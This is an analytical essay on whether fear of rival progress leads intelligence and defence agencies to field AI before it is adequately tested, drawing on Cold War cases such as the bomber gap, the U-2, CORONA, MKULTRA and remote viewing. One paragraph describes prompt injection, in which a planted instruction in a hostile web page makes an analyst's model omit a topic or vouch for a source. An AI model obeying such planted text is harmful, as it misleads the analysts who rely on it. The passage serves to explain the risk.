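# Whether perceived rival progress drives agencies to adopt AI before it is safe

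## What the question asks and what would answer it

Intelligence and defence agencies often justify adopting a new technology quickly by saying that a rival is catching up or already ahead. In recent years, that technology has usually been artificial intelligence (AI). Some officials hold that delay is now the greater danger. Critics reply that fear of a rival leads agencies to field systems that nobody has properly tested.

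Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, told technology firms that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which he directs, could not wait for a risk-free approach because better AI tools everywhere raise the stakes in its competition with adversaries. In a January 2026 memorandum, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, likewise ranked slowness as a worse risk than "imperfect alignment", which roughly means AI that does not quite do what its users intend. Scharre (2021), by contrast, warned in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that the perception of a race could lead states to cut corners on testing even if no arms race existed. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, add that the companies selling military AI have a growing say in how the Pentagon buys and tests it.

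### The terms

Perceived rival progress is what officials believe about a competitor's advance in a technology, whether or not the belief is true.

Adoption means putting a system into regular use for real work. Funding, research and pilot projects come earlier, and much of what agencies fund never reaches a user. In 2018 the US Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for headsets that combine augmented reality with AI. According to Toh and Ayoub, the partnership produced no effective prototype, and the Army has since moved the contract to another firm. The number of projects is also a poor measure of adoption. The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, its deputy director Michael Ellis said in a speech covered in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), but it did not generate an intelligence report with AI until that same year, 2025.

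Premature adoption is adoption before tests have shown that a system works well enough for its intended use, or before anyone is able to oversee that use. The intended use matters a good deal here, since a tool that tidies an analyst's prose needs less proof than one that proposes targets. Test and evaluation, the checking meant to supply that proof, covers how a system behaves under realistic conditions both before and during use. (American documents often use the longer name "test, evaluation, verification and validation".)

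A slow programme can still take some steps too early. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from concept to first operational deployment, but Scharre recounts that it went into production before its first test flight.

### What language models do for analysts, and how they fail

A large language model is an AI system that developers train on very large amounts of text, mostly by having it predict the next fragment of a passage. It can produce and analyse language, and carry out tasks when engineers connect it to other software. An analyst can use one to search a store of reports by meaning instead of exact words, translate messages, summarise a long file or draft part of an assessment. Ellis expects the CIA's tools to help draft key judgements and to compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards, its rules for sound analysis. The tools would also sort incoming material and flag trends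 for a person to review.

Because the model generates likely text, it can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one. A summary may contain a date or a source that appears nowhere in the file. Linking the model to real documents makes these errors rarer and gives the analyst a source to check, but the model can still misreport the document it cites.

Two analysts who ask the same thing in different words may also get different answers, and a question that assumes its conclusion, such as "Why is the brigade preparing to attack?", tends to produce answers that support it. This is a problem for an intelligence service because its assessments should not depend on which analyst asked the question.

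Hidden instructions differ from other problems because an enemy can cause them on purpose. The model receives the analyst's request and the document as one text, and it has no fully reliable way to separate the instructions it should follow from the material it should only read. Someone who expects a foreign service to process a web page can plant an instruction there to omit a topic or vouch for a source. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Intelligence agencies are more exposed to it than most offices because they routinely read hostile material, and the damage can be greater if the model can send messages or move files.

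Automation bias is the human tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Toh and Ayoub warn that commanders and weapons operators, who are supposed to verify AI-generated targets independently, may become too willing to accept them. The bias is probably strongest with tools that are usually right, because a reviewer who has accepted two hundred good summaries has little reason to open the file behind the next one. Testing the model alone will miss this, so testers also have to watch people use it at the speed of the real job.

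### The causal claim, and where it can break

The critics' claim has four steps. Officials come to believe that a rival is gaining, so they field a system earlier than they otherwise would. To meet the earlier date, they cut testing or oversight. As a result, the system fails more often in use or does more harm when it fails. Any one of these steps may not happen even if the others do.

Believing that a rival is making progress may not make an agency adopt AI any sooner. In 2023, with China's numbers in mind, the Biden administration launched the Replicator Initiative to deliver several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025, it had delivered only hundreds. Steckler (2026) interviewed two officials from the programme for *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, and they blamed bureaucratic hurdles. The paper draws on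 Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, which holds that the speed of adoption depends on both money and how much an organisation must change to use a new technology. Armies change slowly, and the U.S. Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test.

An agency can also field AI earlier without cutting testing if it shortens its purchasing, hires more testers or begins with uses where mistakes do little harm. For this reason, Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* rejects the idea that agencies must choose between fast adoption and responsible use. Recent American policy gives this view some support. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) finds competition with China behind the defence AI policies of both Biden and Trump, yet Biden told federal agencies in a 2023 executive order to test AI models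 rigorously. Trump set out to end Biden's rules on advanced models soon after taking office in 2025. In June 2026 he issued two directives that were more cautious but still sought faster adoption, as Klare (2026) reports in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. China was the main rival throughout, so rivalry by itself evidently does not determine the amount of testing, though officials' estimates of Chinese progress may have changed over that time.

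Testing can suffer even without a rival. The development of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, had every element of the critics' chain except a rival. The programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect called vortex ring state, which later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. Government investigators cited schedule pressure, and the programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

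Rushing a system may lead to failures in testing, where they do less harm than in service. The American missile defence system THAAD began testing in 1995 and failed for years. Its manufacturer, Lockheed, told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame. The first system did not enter service until 2008. Development was hasty, but testing kept a faulty design from reaching soldiers.

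### Other reasons to move fast

A rival's progress is only one possible reason an agency might adopt AI early. The simplest alternative is that analysts have more material than they can read. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) attributes the CIA's interest in AI to the vast amounts of information that spies and their tools collect. An agency with that problem would want AI even if no other country had it, and we would expect adoption to rise with the size of the backlog.

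If commercial availability drives adoption instead, agencies should adopt AI after new products are released. Toh and Ayoub trace the government's push to use large general-purpose models to the arrival of ChatGPT in 2022, and the January 2026 memorandum itself describes the race as fuelled by innovation in America's private sector.

Agencies also adopt AI because politicians order them to. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* records that both congressional armed services committees put provisions in their 2026 defence bills directing the Pentagon to integrate commercial AI. The effect of such orders is hard to separate from the effect of perceived rival progress, because an official who adopts AI on Congress's instructions may be acting on Congress's belief about China. Steckler says that competition with China and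 the war in Ukraine have raised the political will for faster procurement.

Budgets and careers also matter. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data-analysis firm Palantir, has argued that the West has lost deterrence against China because of excessive regulation and bureaucracy. Palantir's share of defence revenue has grown faster than that of most comparable contractors. Sankar may be sincere, but a warning that helps the speaker's business is weaker evidence than one that goes against the speaker's interests. Inside the services, career incentives can prolong the use of a bad system as well as speed up the adoption of a new one. The Army kept pairing Apache helicopters with ageing Shadow drones until 2025, though units had started leaving the drones behind on combat deployments. Steckler, who served in a squadron that won an award partly for its commitment to the pairing, blames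 a culture that promotes people who report success.

In an actual war, the enemy's progress is hardly a matter of perception. Ukraine's leaders at first resisted small piloted drones as too low-tech, but accepted them when the front line would otherwise have lost more ground. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that such wars also speed up adoption elsewhere, because weapons proven in combat shorten every rival's planning horizon. Governments watching from a distance would then treat the war as evidence about their own rivals.

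These motives seldom occur alone. Schmid, Lambach, Diehl and colleagues (2025) found in *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* that economic and security interests were mixed with a concern for status in the competition over AI. The useful test is therefore whether the agency would have adopted the system at about the same date if its officials had not believed that a rival was gaining.

### Arming against a rival and arming for reasons at home

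Scholars of arms races have studied a version of this problem for decades. Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which Scharre uses, requires two or more states to increase military spending abnormally fast at the same time because they are competing with each other, rather than because of unrelated domestic forces. Wallace took growth of 4 to 5 percent a year, after inflation, as the historical norm and put arms races above 10 percent. Scharre found no AI arms race by that standard, since one estimate put American defence spending on AI research for 2020 at $5 billion, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget.

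Budgets have grown since. Toh and Ayoub put the Pentagon's budget for 2026 at $1 trillion, more than 13 percent above the year before. This is one country's increase in a single year, unadjusted for inflation and covering every kind of spending, so it still falls well short of an arms race by Wallace's definition. But the absence of an arms race in this sense is weak evidence that agencies test AI properly, because an agency can rush testing on a small programme as easily as on a large one.

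Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, asks instead whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself. Arming is the right policy if the state's security situation calls for it, even at the risk of provoking a war, but a build-up poorly suited to that situation leaves the state less safe. Domestic interests are a common cause of such unsuitable build-ups.

For AI, this means that hurry is not always a mistake. An agency with good evidence that a rival is about to gain a serious advantage might reasonably accept a system with known faults. Steckler makes a similar allowance for wars of survival, in which fielding a system too late can be as deadly as fielding it too soon. The argument for hurry is much weaker if the belief about the rival is false, or if people with something to sell are sustaining it. Many of the steps a state takes for its own safety also make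 other states less safe, and they respond, which political scientists call the security dilemma. A programme begun on a false alarm can therefore bring about the rival progress that its sponsors feared, so the belief has to be judged by whether it was true when officials acted on it.

### Four questions for each case

1. Did officials believe that a rival was gaining, and was it true? The best evidence is a confidential estimate written before the decision, set beside the rival's own records once they become available. Public statements count for less. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes talk of an AI race with China as a political tool for holding off regulation, and a politician can use that tool without believing in the race. The wording of an estimate matters too. American intelligence called China "the most capable competitor" in its 2026 threat assessment, according to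 Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). That ranks China. It does not show that China was closing the gap.

2. Did the belief, rather than something else, set the pace? A schedule that officials moved up after bad news about a rival would count in favour, especially if they gave that reason in private. It would count against if the agency was already moving at that speed before the news, or if similar agencies with no such rival moved just as fast.

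3. Did officials cut tests or oversight? Here the evidence should be specific, like the 70 tests that the V-22 programme skipped. Faster buying is not enough. Ratcliffe says that the CIA once needed up to 24 months to acquire a new technology and at least nine more to assess its security, and that the agency now aims to complete most acquisitions within six months. Those figures are compatible with a thinner security check, and also with a shorter queue for the same one.

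4. Did failures follow? Accidents happen in every military, so one failure proves little. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020. What would count is a rise in the rate of failure after the cut, or a particular failure that the missing test would probably have caught.

Secrecy makes all four harder to establish. Toh and Ayoub note that the American military's AI inventories are secret, and defence bodies with intelligence missions may classify some or all of their AI spending. An agency misled by its software has good reason to keep quiet, and one that tries a model, finds it unreliable and shelves it will usually leave no public trace either. The public record therefore omits cases of both failure and restraint, and outsiders can't tell which it omits more often. Agencies also tend to publish material that makes them look good. In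 2024 the Army was still issuing papers praising the Apache and Shadow pairing, months after announcing that it would end the programme. The evidence improves somewhat with time. Governments have opened many of their Cold War files, so historians can often compare what officials feared then with what the rival actually had.

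## 1950 to 1995: spy planes, satellites and mind research begun from fear of Soviet progress

American officials in the early 1950s knew very little about Soviet forces. *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance*, a history that Pedlow and Welzenbach (1992) wrote for the agency from its secret files, describes an August 1953 meeting of a panel of Air Force advisers. A CIA officer told the panel that the best photographs of the Soviet interior were ones the German air force had taken during the Second World War, and that they reached only as far as the Urals.

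Soviet scientists exploded an atomic bomb in 1949, nearly three years before American experts expected one, and a hydrogen bomb in August 1953, only nine months after the first American test. Americans therefore had good reason to believe that the Soviet Union was catching up.

Fear of Soviet progress helped start four secret programmes. The U-2 spy plane and the CORONA satellite gave the United States some of its best intelligence of the Cold War. The MKULTRA drug experiments and the psychic-spying project later called Stargate went on for years without producing anything of proven use. MKULTRA also harmed people who had not agreed to take part.

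### The bomber gap

In 1953 an American military attaché spotted a new long-range jet bomber, which NATO called the Bison, at an airfield south of Moscow. The Soviet Union showed it off at the May Day celebrations of 1954, and within weeks an American news magazine asked whether Russia was winning the arms race.

Moscow's Aviation Day in July 1955 caused the worst fright. *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, CIA's introduction to its declassified estimates, says the Soviet air force seems to have flown the same ten Bison jet bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations, so that observers thought they had seen at least twenty. Analysts assumed that twice as many existed as had flown. In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's CIA collection, *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the journalist Fred Kaplan puts the count at 28 and calls the story of the second pass an unconfirmed theory. American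 forecasts jumped afterward. In 1954 analysts had expected about 100 Soviet jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. In March 1956 they expected 400 Bisons, plus 300 propeller-driven Bears.

The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in all, and kept about 100 Bears in service.

In the March 1956 estimate, the analysts acknowledged that their evidence was "incomplete and sometimes even fragmentary" and that they had relied partly on judgements of what Soviet leaders would think they needed. Those judgements were the estimate's weak point. According to Kaplan, American targeting studies had suggested that an attack on the United States would take around 500 bombers. Analysts who assumed that Moscow wanted to be able to make such an attack then interpreted the evidence from the bomber factory on that assumption.

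CIA economists found the mistake by looking at the bombers' tail numbers. In photographs taken near the Moscow factory, the numbers on the Bisons ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building bombers in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed batches of ten, so production was about half the official estimate.

The Air Force resisted this. It supplied most of the analysis of Soviet bombers, and a large Soviet bomber force was the best argument for a large American one. The Army competed with the Air Force for money, and Army intelligence sided with the economists.

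### The U-2

In March 1954, President Eisenhower told his science advisers that he feared the Soviet Bison bomber might be used in a surprise attack, and asked for their help. The same fear led the government to fund new early-warning radars. The advisers chose a Lockheed design that the Air Force had rejected, essentially a glider with a jet engine, which they believed could find and photograph the Bison fleet. Eisenhower approved it on 24 November 1954. The first U-2 flew on 4 August 1955, and one crossed the Soviet Union in July 1956, about nineteen months after the approval.

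Officials believed that a rival was gaining, and that belief set the pace, but much of the time they saved came from cutting paperwork. The CIA told Lockheed what the aircraft had to achieve and left out the Air Force's more rigid technical specifications. Engineers worked within fifty feet of the assembly line and made changes in pencil on the drawings. Before the contract was signed, Richard Bissell, who ran the project for the CIA, kept work moving by posting a cheque to the designer's home.

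The U-2 was dangerous to fly. Lockheed built it to withstand the forces a transport plane would meet, well below the standard for combat aircraft. At its greatest height, it stalled at a speed only six knots below the one at which buffeting could tear off its wings or tail. The designers accepted these risks because a stronger airframe would have been too heavy to fly above 70,000 feet, and Soviet fighters could have reached it at lower altitudes. Haste doesn't explain the danger, since they would have faced the same choice with ten years to design the plane.

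Training is a better place to look for a drawback of developing the plane quickly. Lockheed had no two-seat version, so instructors taught pilots on the ground and then talked to them by radio while they flew. A two-seater took almost fifteen years to arrive.

The U-2 was tested fairly thoroughly. Its engines began failing at high altitude in September 1955 and kept failing until a better engine became available in the spring of 1956. In April 1956, U-2s made eight flights across the United States as part of a standard Air Force readiness inspection. On the last day, an engine failed twice near the Mississippi, and the pilot glided more than 300 miles on the way to an emergency landing at Albuquerque. The inspecting colonel still declared the unit ready, and a high-level Pentagon panel agreed.

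Four U-2s crashed in 1956, killing three pilots. In August one pilot climbed too steeply after take-off and stalled, an error that more experienced U-2 pilots knew how to avoid and that a two-seat trainer might have prevented. But the first man to die was a test pilot, and an oxygen leak caused the last crash, so the crashes don't seem to share a single missing safeguard. The CIA was in a greater hurry than the Air Force, but Pedlow and Welzenbach found that its pilots had far fewer accidents in the same aircraft, and they credit its stricter medical and psychological selection.

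*Metz, France*, an online museum history, records that the July 1956 flights photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them. Based on this evidence, the White House refused Air Force requests for additional B-52 bombers. The aircraft that took the photographs had been built partly out of fear of the Bison, and the photographs showed that this fear was exaggerated. Because they were secret, most of Congress continued to argue without them.

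### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced, truthfully, that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American analysts then had to guess how many missiles would follow, and in November they said that the Soviet Union could have 500 by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash effort.

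Nobody had evidence of 500 missiles, and Kaplan traces the figure to the bomber forecast. He argues that when the bombers failed to appear, Air Force intelligence applied the same number to missiles and kept its assumptions about what Soviet leaders wanted.

The estimate that officials approved in February 1960 was more cautious, and it counted missiles on launchers, which is what matters in a war. It was still badly wrong. The CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, in an essay that Bird and Bird include, set its forecasts beside the figures that later analysis produced:

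| Date | Soviet launchers in fact | Air Force forecast | Forecast by most agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The main technical error was assuming that the Soviet Union would deploy its first missile, the SS-6, in large numbers. The SS-6 was a good space rocket but a poor weapon, because it needed enormous support facilities and its supercooled fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. Moscow put very few into service and waited for better missiles. Meanwhile the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of mass production, and in June 1959 CIA analysts accepted his claim as fact.

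The Air Force and others had reasons to favor high estimates of Soviet missiles. The Air Force wanted thousands of missiles of its own. Thomas Lanphier, who told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests, worked for Convair, which made the American Atlas missile. Symington was preparing to run for president and wanted a scandal to use against the Eisenhower administration. Eisenhower was less easily alarmed, having learned from an aide how the bomber gap had vanished.

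The Army and Navy had the opposite interest, and their forecasts were the most accurate. Few people at the CIA or in the Air Force took them seriously, partly because both services clearly stood to gain from a small Soviet missile force. The previous section rightly treated a warning that helps the speaker's business as weak evidence, but here the same rule led officials to dismiss the better forecast. An estimate from an interested party still has to be checked against the facts, which almost nobody had in 1960.

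The false belief that the Soviet Union led in missiles may have sped up American weapons programmes. Bird and Bird say that the Soviet successes of 1957 led Washington to start or accelerate about a dozen strategic attack programmes at the same time. The United States put its first intercontinental missiles into service in 1959 and was ahead by 1961 at the latest. It is harder to say how much of this came from the intelligence estimates. A draft talking paper, CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), argues that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and blames the Soviet surge in missiles and space flight. The agency was defending its own work, but the argument is reasonable, because anyone with a radio set could hear Sputnik while very few people had read the secret estimates.

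### CORONA and the last flight over Russia

A U-2 could photograph only a strip of land on each flight, and the Soviet Union covered a sixth of the world's land. Analysts could confirm that a few missiles existed from one good picture, but to rule out hundreds they needed pictures of nearly everywhere the missiles could be.

Eisenhower approved the CORONA satellite in February 1958, four months after Sputnik. Soviet progress probably explains why the administration wanted a simpler system sooner, but it did not create the idea, since the Air Force had been working on reconnaissance satellites before Sputnik. Officials meant the satellite as a stopgap until something better was ready, according to *CORONA*, an account by the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites.

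The satellite took photographs on film and dropped it back to earth in a capsule, which an aircraft was supposed to catch in the air. *Lockheed WS-117L*, a technical history, lists failures in almost every part of the system, including exploding boosters, faulty upper stages, camera and film failures, and capsules that crews could not recover. The first launch with a camera, in June 1959, did not reach orbit. The first twelve missions failed, and the thirteenth worked but was a test without film. The fourteenth, launched on 18 August 1960, thirty months after approval, returned pictures of 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, more usable coverage than all the U-2 flights over the country had produced.

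The twelve failures in a row did fairly little harm beyond the loss of money and, more importantly, time. No pilot was on board, so a rocket that blew up over the Pacific or a capsule that sank there gave Moscow no prisoner to put on trial. Engineers could usually work out which part had failed and fix it before the next attempt, and no commander was relying on the system in the meantime. Above all, a failed launch produced no pictures that could mislead analysts.

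The time mattered because the U-2 was still flying. Its backers had told the CIA in 1954 that it would fly out of reach of Soviet interceptors and would have a good chance of escaping detection. But Soviet radar picked up the first flights, and Moscow protested within days. Eisenhower approved flights into Soviet airspace reluctantly and once stopped them for sixteen months, but he gave way as pressure grew at home to find out how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

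On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down Francis Gary Powers's U-2. His route would have taken him over suspected missile bases at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. A summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later, and Eisenhower ended the flights over the Soviet Union. Powers survived, and a Soviet court convicted him of spying. The CORONA spy satellite programme succeeded that August.

This is the clearest case in the U-2's history of officials accepting more danger because of what they believed about Soviet progress. The aircraft had been working for almost four years, so this was not premature adoption. Soviet air defences had improved, but the people who wanted the pictures kept asking for another flight.

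Fear of a Soviet missile lead had helped to pay for the CORONA satellites, which took another year to show that the lead did not exist. The August 1960 film showed no missile bases, and the next successful mission, in December, photographed the first one. By the summer of 1961, better pictures had confirmed two more complexes and ruled out many suspected sites. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had already told his handlers that Khrushchev was bluffing. In September 1961, American analysts cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25.

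Rushing CORONA does not seem to have meant skipping any meaningful testing, because the failed launches served as tests. Far fewer failures followed once it was in service. The NRO kept CORONA, intended as a stopgap, for almost twelve years and 145 missions.

### MKULTRA

In the early 1950s many Americans thought that communist governments had learned to control minds. Cardinal József Mindszenty had looked dazed as he confessed to absurd crimes at a show trial in Hungary in 1949, and American airmen captured in Korea had confessed to waging germ warfare. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, gave a speech on Soviet "brain warfare" on 10 April 1953 and approved MKULTRA three days later.

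Turner (1977), in *Prepared Statement of Admiral Stansfield Turner, Director of Central Intelligence*, describes MKULTRA as an umbrella under which the CIA paid for many sensitive projects between 1953 and 1964, including research on drugs and on changing behaviour. The CIA's *Statement of Director of Central Intelligence* (1977) also lists MKULTRA work that had nothing to do with behaviour, so the size of the whole programme is a poor guide to the size of the drug research.

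The evidence of a Soviet lead was thin. John Marks gives a well-known example in *The Search for the "Manchurian Candidate"* (1979). In 1953 the CIA heard that Sandoz, the Swiss company that made LSD, had ten kilograms for sale, and sent two men to buy all of it before the Russians could. Sandoz told them it had made only about 40 grams since discovering the drug. An American attaché had apparently confused milligrams with kilograms.

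Lawrence Hinkle and Harold Wolff, two doctors who studied communist interrogation for the CIA, reported in *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination of "Enemies of the States"* (1956) that Soviet and Chinese interrogators got confessions by old police methods such as isolation, exhaustion and constant pressure. They found no secret drug or technique, so Americans had been wrong to infer a scientific breakthrough from the confessions.

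Fear of Soviet progress better explains why the mind research began than why it continued. The record of the main hearing, the U.S. Senate's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977), reprints the findings of the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies. The committee found that officials first wanted a defence against drugs that an enemy might use on Americans, but soon became more interested in using drugs on people to get information out of them or control them.

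Many of the people in the experiments had not consented, and others had consented in name only. At a federal hospital in Kentucky, prisoners addicted to drugs signed a general consent form, took hallucinogens and received the drug they were addicted to as a reward. From 1955, federal narcotics agents working with the CIA gave LSD to unsuspecting people they met in bars or brought to apartments in New York and San Francisco. The agents had no medical training. Some of their subjects were ill for hours or days, and at least one went to hospital, but the agents could only enquire discreetly afterwards because open enquiries would have revealed what they had done.

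One of the earliest victims was Frank Olson, a civilian scientist who worked for the Army at Fort Detrick. In November 1953 he drank a liqueur that CIA officers had secretly spiked with LSD. He became severely disturbed, and some days later he fell to his death from a hotel window in New York. Turner says that he leaped, but Olson's family has long disputed the official account. Dulles sent the officers responsible letters of criticism but kept the letters out of their personnel files. Testing on unwitting people continued for another ten years.

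Few people were in a position to stop MKULTRA. Dulles had exempted it from the CIA's usual financial controls, and its managers kept no records of how they planned and approved the tests on unwitting people. In 1963 John Earman, the CIA's inspector general, examined the programme. He warned that the tests put the rights of American citizens at risk, and that much of the medical profession would think the research unethical. He recommended that the CIA stop testing unwitting people.

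The tests stopped, but Richard Helms, who then ran the agency's clandestine operations and later became its director, wanted to resume them. He argued that without realistic testing the CIA was becoming less able to keep up with Soviet advances. He was still using Soviet progress as a reason to experiment on people without their knowledge ten years after the LSD scare and seven years after Hinkle and Wolff's study. He may have believed the argument or only found it convenient, but his superiors did not restart the tests.

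In 1973 Helms had most of the MKULTRA files destroyed. Olson's death and the drug tests became public in 1975, during the Church Committee's investigation and a separate presidential inquiry. In 1977 CIA staff found seven boxes of papers that had escaped destruction, mostly financial records, and the Senate held its hearing that August. By then Sidney Gottlieb, the chemist who had run MKULTRA, had decided that the drugs were too unpredictable to be much use in operations.

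### Remote viewing

Remote viewing is the supposed ability to describe a distant place or a hidden object by thought alone. American intelligence agencies spent about $20 million on it over roughly two decades.

In 1972 John LaMothe, an Army medical intelligence officer, wrote a report for the Defense Intelligence Agency on Soviet research into influencing people. In the report, *Controlled Offensive Behavior: USSR*, he said that Soviet psychic research might eventually let Moscow read secret American documents, disable equipment from afar or even kill officials at a distance. He drew in part on *Psychic Discoveries Behind the Iron Curtain*, a popular 1970 book. The Soviet Union did fund some psychic research, but nobody has since produced good evidence that it gave Soviet spies anything they could use.

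A report about American research had helped prompt the Soviet effort that worried LaMothe. In 1960 a French magazine claimed that the US Navy had sent telepathic messages to the submarine *Nautilus*. The Navy denied it, and the experiment probably never took place, but Leonid Vasiliev, a physiologist in Leningrad, cited the story when he argued for Soviet research on telepathy.

The CIA began funding experiments at the Stanford Research Institute in California in 1972 but had largely lost interest by the end of the decade. The Army and the Defense Intelligence Agency continued the work under a series of names, the last of which was Stargate, with help from supporters in Congress. Charlie Rose, a member of the House intelligence committee, argued in 1979 that the country would be in serious trouble if the Russians had the ability and the United States did not. The same argument could be made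 for any imaginable weapon, because it does not depend on evidence that the weapon exists.

Military and intelligence organisations also used the programme outside the laboratory. From 1986 to early 1995, they gave its viewers more than 200 tasks, such as describing a foreign building or finding a missing person. This was a clear case of premature adoption as defined here, because the viewers were doing regular work for real customers when no test had shown that they could do it. In 1988 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, told the Army that 130 years of research had given no scientific justification for belief in psychic powers, but the viewers continued working for another seven years.

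In 1995 Congress moved the programme to the CIA and asked for an outside evaluation. The American Institutes for Research carried it out and hired two reviewers who were likely to disagree: Jessica Utts, a sympathetic statistician who had worked with the Stanford team, and Ray Hyman, a psychologist and longtime sceptic.

In a typical experiment, a viewer described a picture that was hidden somewhere else. A judge who didn't know which picture had been hidden then ranked five pictures, the hidden one and four decoys, by how well they matched the description. Guesswork would put the right picture first about one time in five. Viewers did better than that over many trials, and both reviewers agreed that the results of the better experiments were too strong to put down to luck.

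Utts thought that by the ordinary standards of science the experiments had established psychic ability, and that researchers should stop trying to prove it and study how it worked. Hyman answered that something else in the experiments might have caused the results to differ from chance. The head of the research had judged many of the matches himself, and independent laboratories had not repeated the recent experiments. Researchers also had no theory of remote viewing, which they defined only as whatever remained after they had ruled out other explanations. Hyman's argument is stronger, because statistics can show that a result is not due to luck, but researchers can only find the cause by changing the experiment.

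For an intelligence agency, usefulness mattered more than laboratory results. *An Evaluation of Remote Viewing* (1995), the overall evaluation by Michael Mumford, Andrew Rose and David Goslin, examined what the viewers' reports had contributed to intelligence work. The reports were vague, often wrong about details and open to many readings. Some viewers had known background facts about their targets, and some reports had been altered to agree with what was already known. The evaluators found no case in which remote viewing had guided an intelligence operation. Even if Utts was right about the laboratory results, the programme had failed to produce useful intelligence. The CIA closed it that year.

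### Did honest feedback make the difference?

The U-2 and CORONA succeeded largely because their results were quick and clear, while failures in MKULTRA and Stargate could be hidden. Everyone involved in CORONA knew of a failure by the end of the day, whereas a sympathetic reader could usually find something that fitted in a failed remote viewer's report. Clear failures helped CORONA's managers because they learned something from each one about what to change. Had officials simply counted failures, they might have cancelled CORONA after its twelfth and kept Stargate for its promising statistics.

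But feedback is not enough if the people who receive it can ignore it. Olson's death in MKULTRA's first year was about as clear a warning as a programme can get, yet its managers carried on. The inspector general's report did stop the tests on unwitting people, but it came a decade later. The Air Force similarly resisted unwelcome news. In June 1961, with satellite pictures already coming in, it still estimated that the Soviets had 120 or more launchers, when they had 4.

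The reconnaissance programmes had an advantage because outside scientists had designed the U-2 project and reported to Eisenhower, who had no bomber fleet to defend and used the pictures to turn down requests for more aircraft. The U-2 was also a closely held secret, and Dulles paid for it from a fund whose spending he did not have to account for in the normal way, so secrecy alone was not the obstacle. MKULTRA's secrecy was worse because it kept out everyone who might have objected, including the people taking the drugs.

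Another, simpler explanation is that cameras and rockets work. Engineers in 1954 understood the physics of the U-2 well enough to predict how high it would fly, but no one has ever had comparable grounds for expecting telepathy to work. Better feedback would not have made remote viewing succeed, but it might have ended the project in the 1970s, when the CIA lost interest. Instead, the Army and the Defense Intelligence Agency continued it for most of the next two decades, until four years after the Soviet Union collapsed.

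## 1960 to 1983: false alarms from new missile warning systems

Film from the CORONA satellites came back far too slowly to warn of an attack, since a missile fired from the Soviet Union would reach the United States in about half an hour. Both superpowers therefore built systems to detect a launch and alert commanders within minutes, but these systems sometimes gave false alarms.

### How a signal becomes an alert

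*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes the American system as it stood that year. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars detected the missile itself some minutes later. The designers wanted both because something that fools a heat sensor will seldom fool a radar as well.

Most of the data went to NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command in Colorado. Its computers analysed it and sent the results to the Pentagon's command centre, the centre's backup in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and one type of radar also sent their readings directly to all these posts, so duty officers could check NORAD's results against them.

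Officers then conferred by telephone. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine "missile display conferences", and 78 more because of a possible threat to North America. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a second kind of conference brought in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and commanders could start protecting their forces. There were four of these conferences between October 1979 and June 1980. The third kind, the missile attack conference, would have included the president, but nobody had ever called one.

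False indications were part of the daily work, because a sensor that catches every missile will also respond to other things. A false alarm therefore does not by itself show that a system was rushed into use.

### The moon over Thule, October 1960

In June 1955 the Air Force proposed three giant radar stations to detect Soviet missiles coming over the North Pole. It soon shelved the plan because it would have cost about $1.3 billion. Sputnik went up in October 1957, and by 7 November the Air Force had revived the idea as the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS). The lower cost estimate, about $750 million, must have helped, but Ray attributes the revival to Sputnik in *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an Air Force study, and the timing makes this hard to doubt.

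The fear was partly justified, but the planners overestimated Soviet missile strength, as others did during the missile gap. They expected the Soviet Union to be able to launch 100 missiles by 1960.

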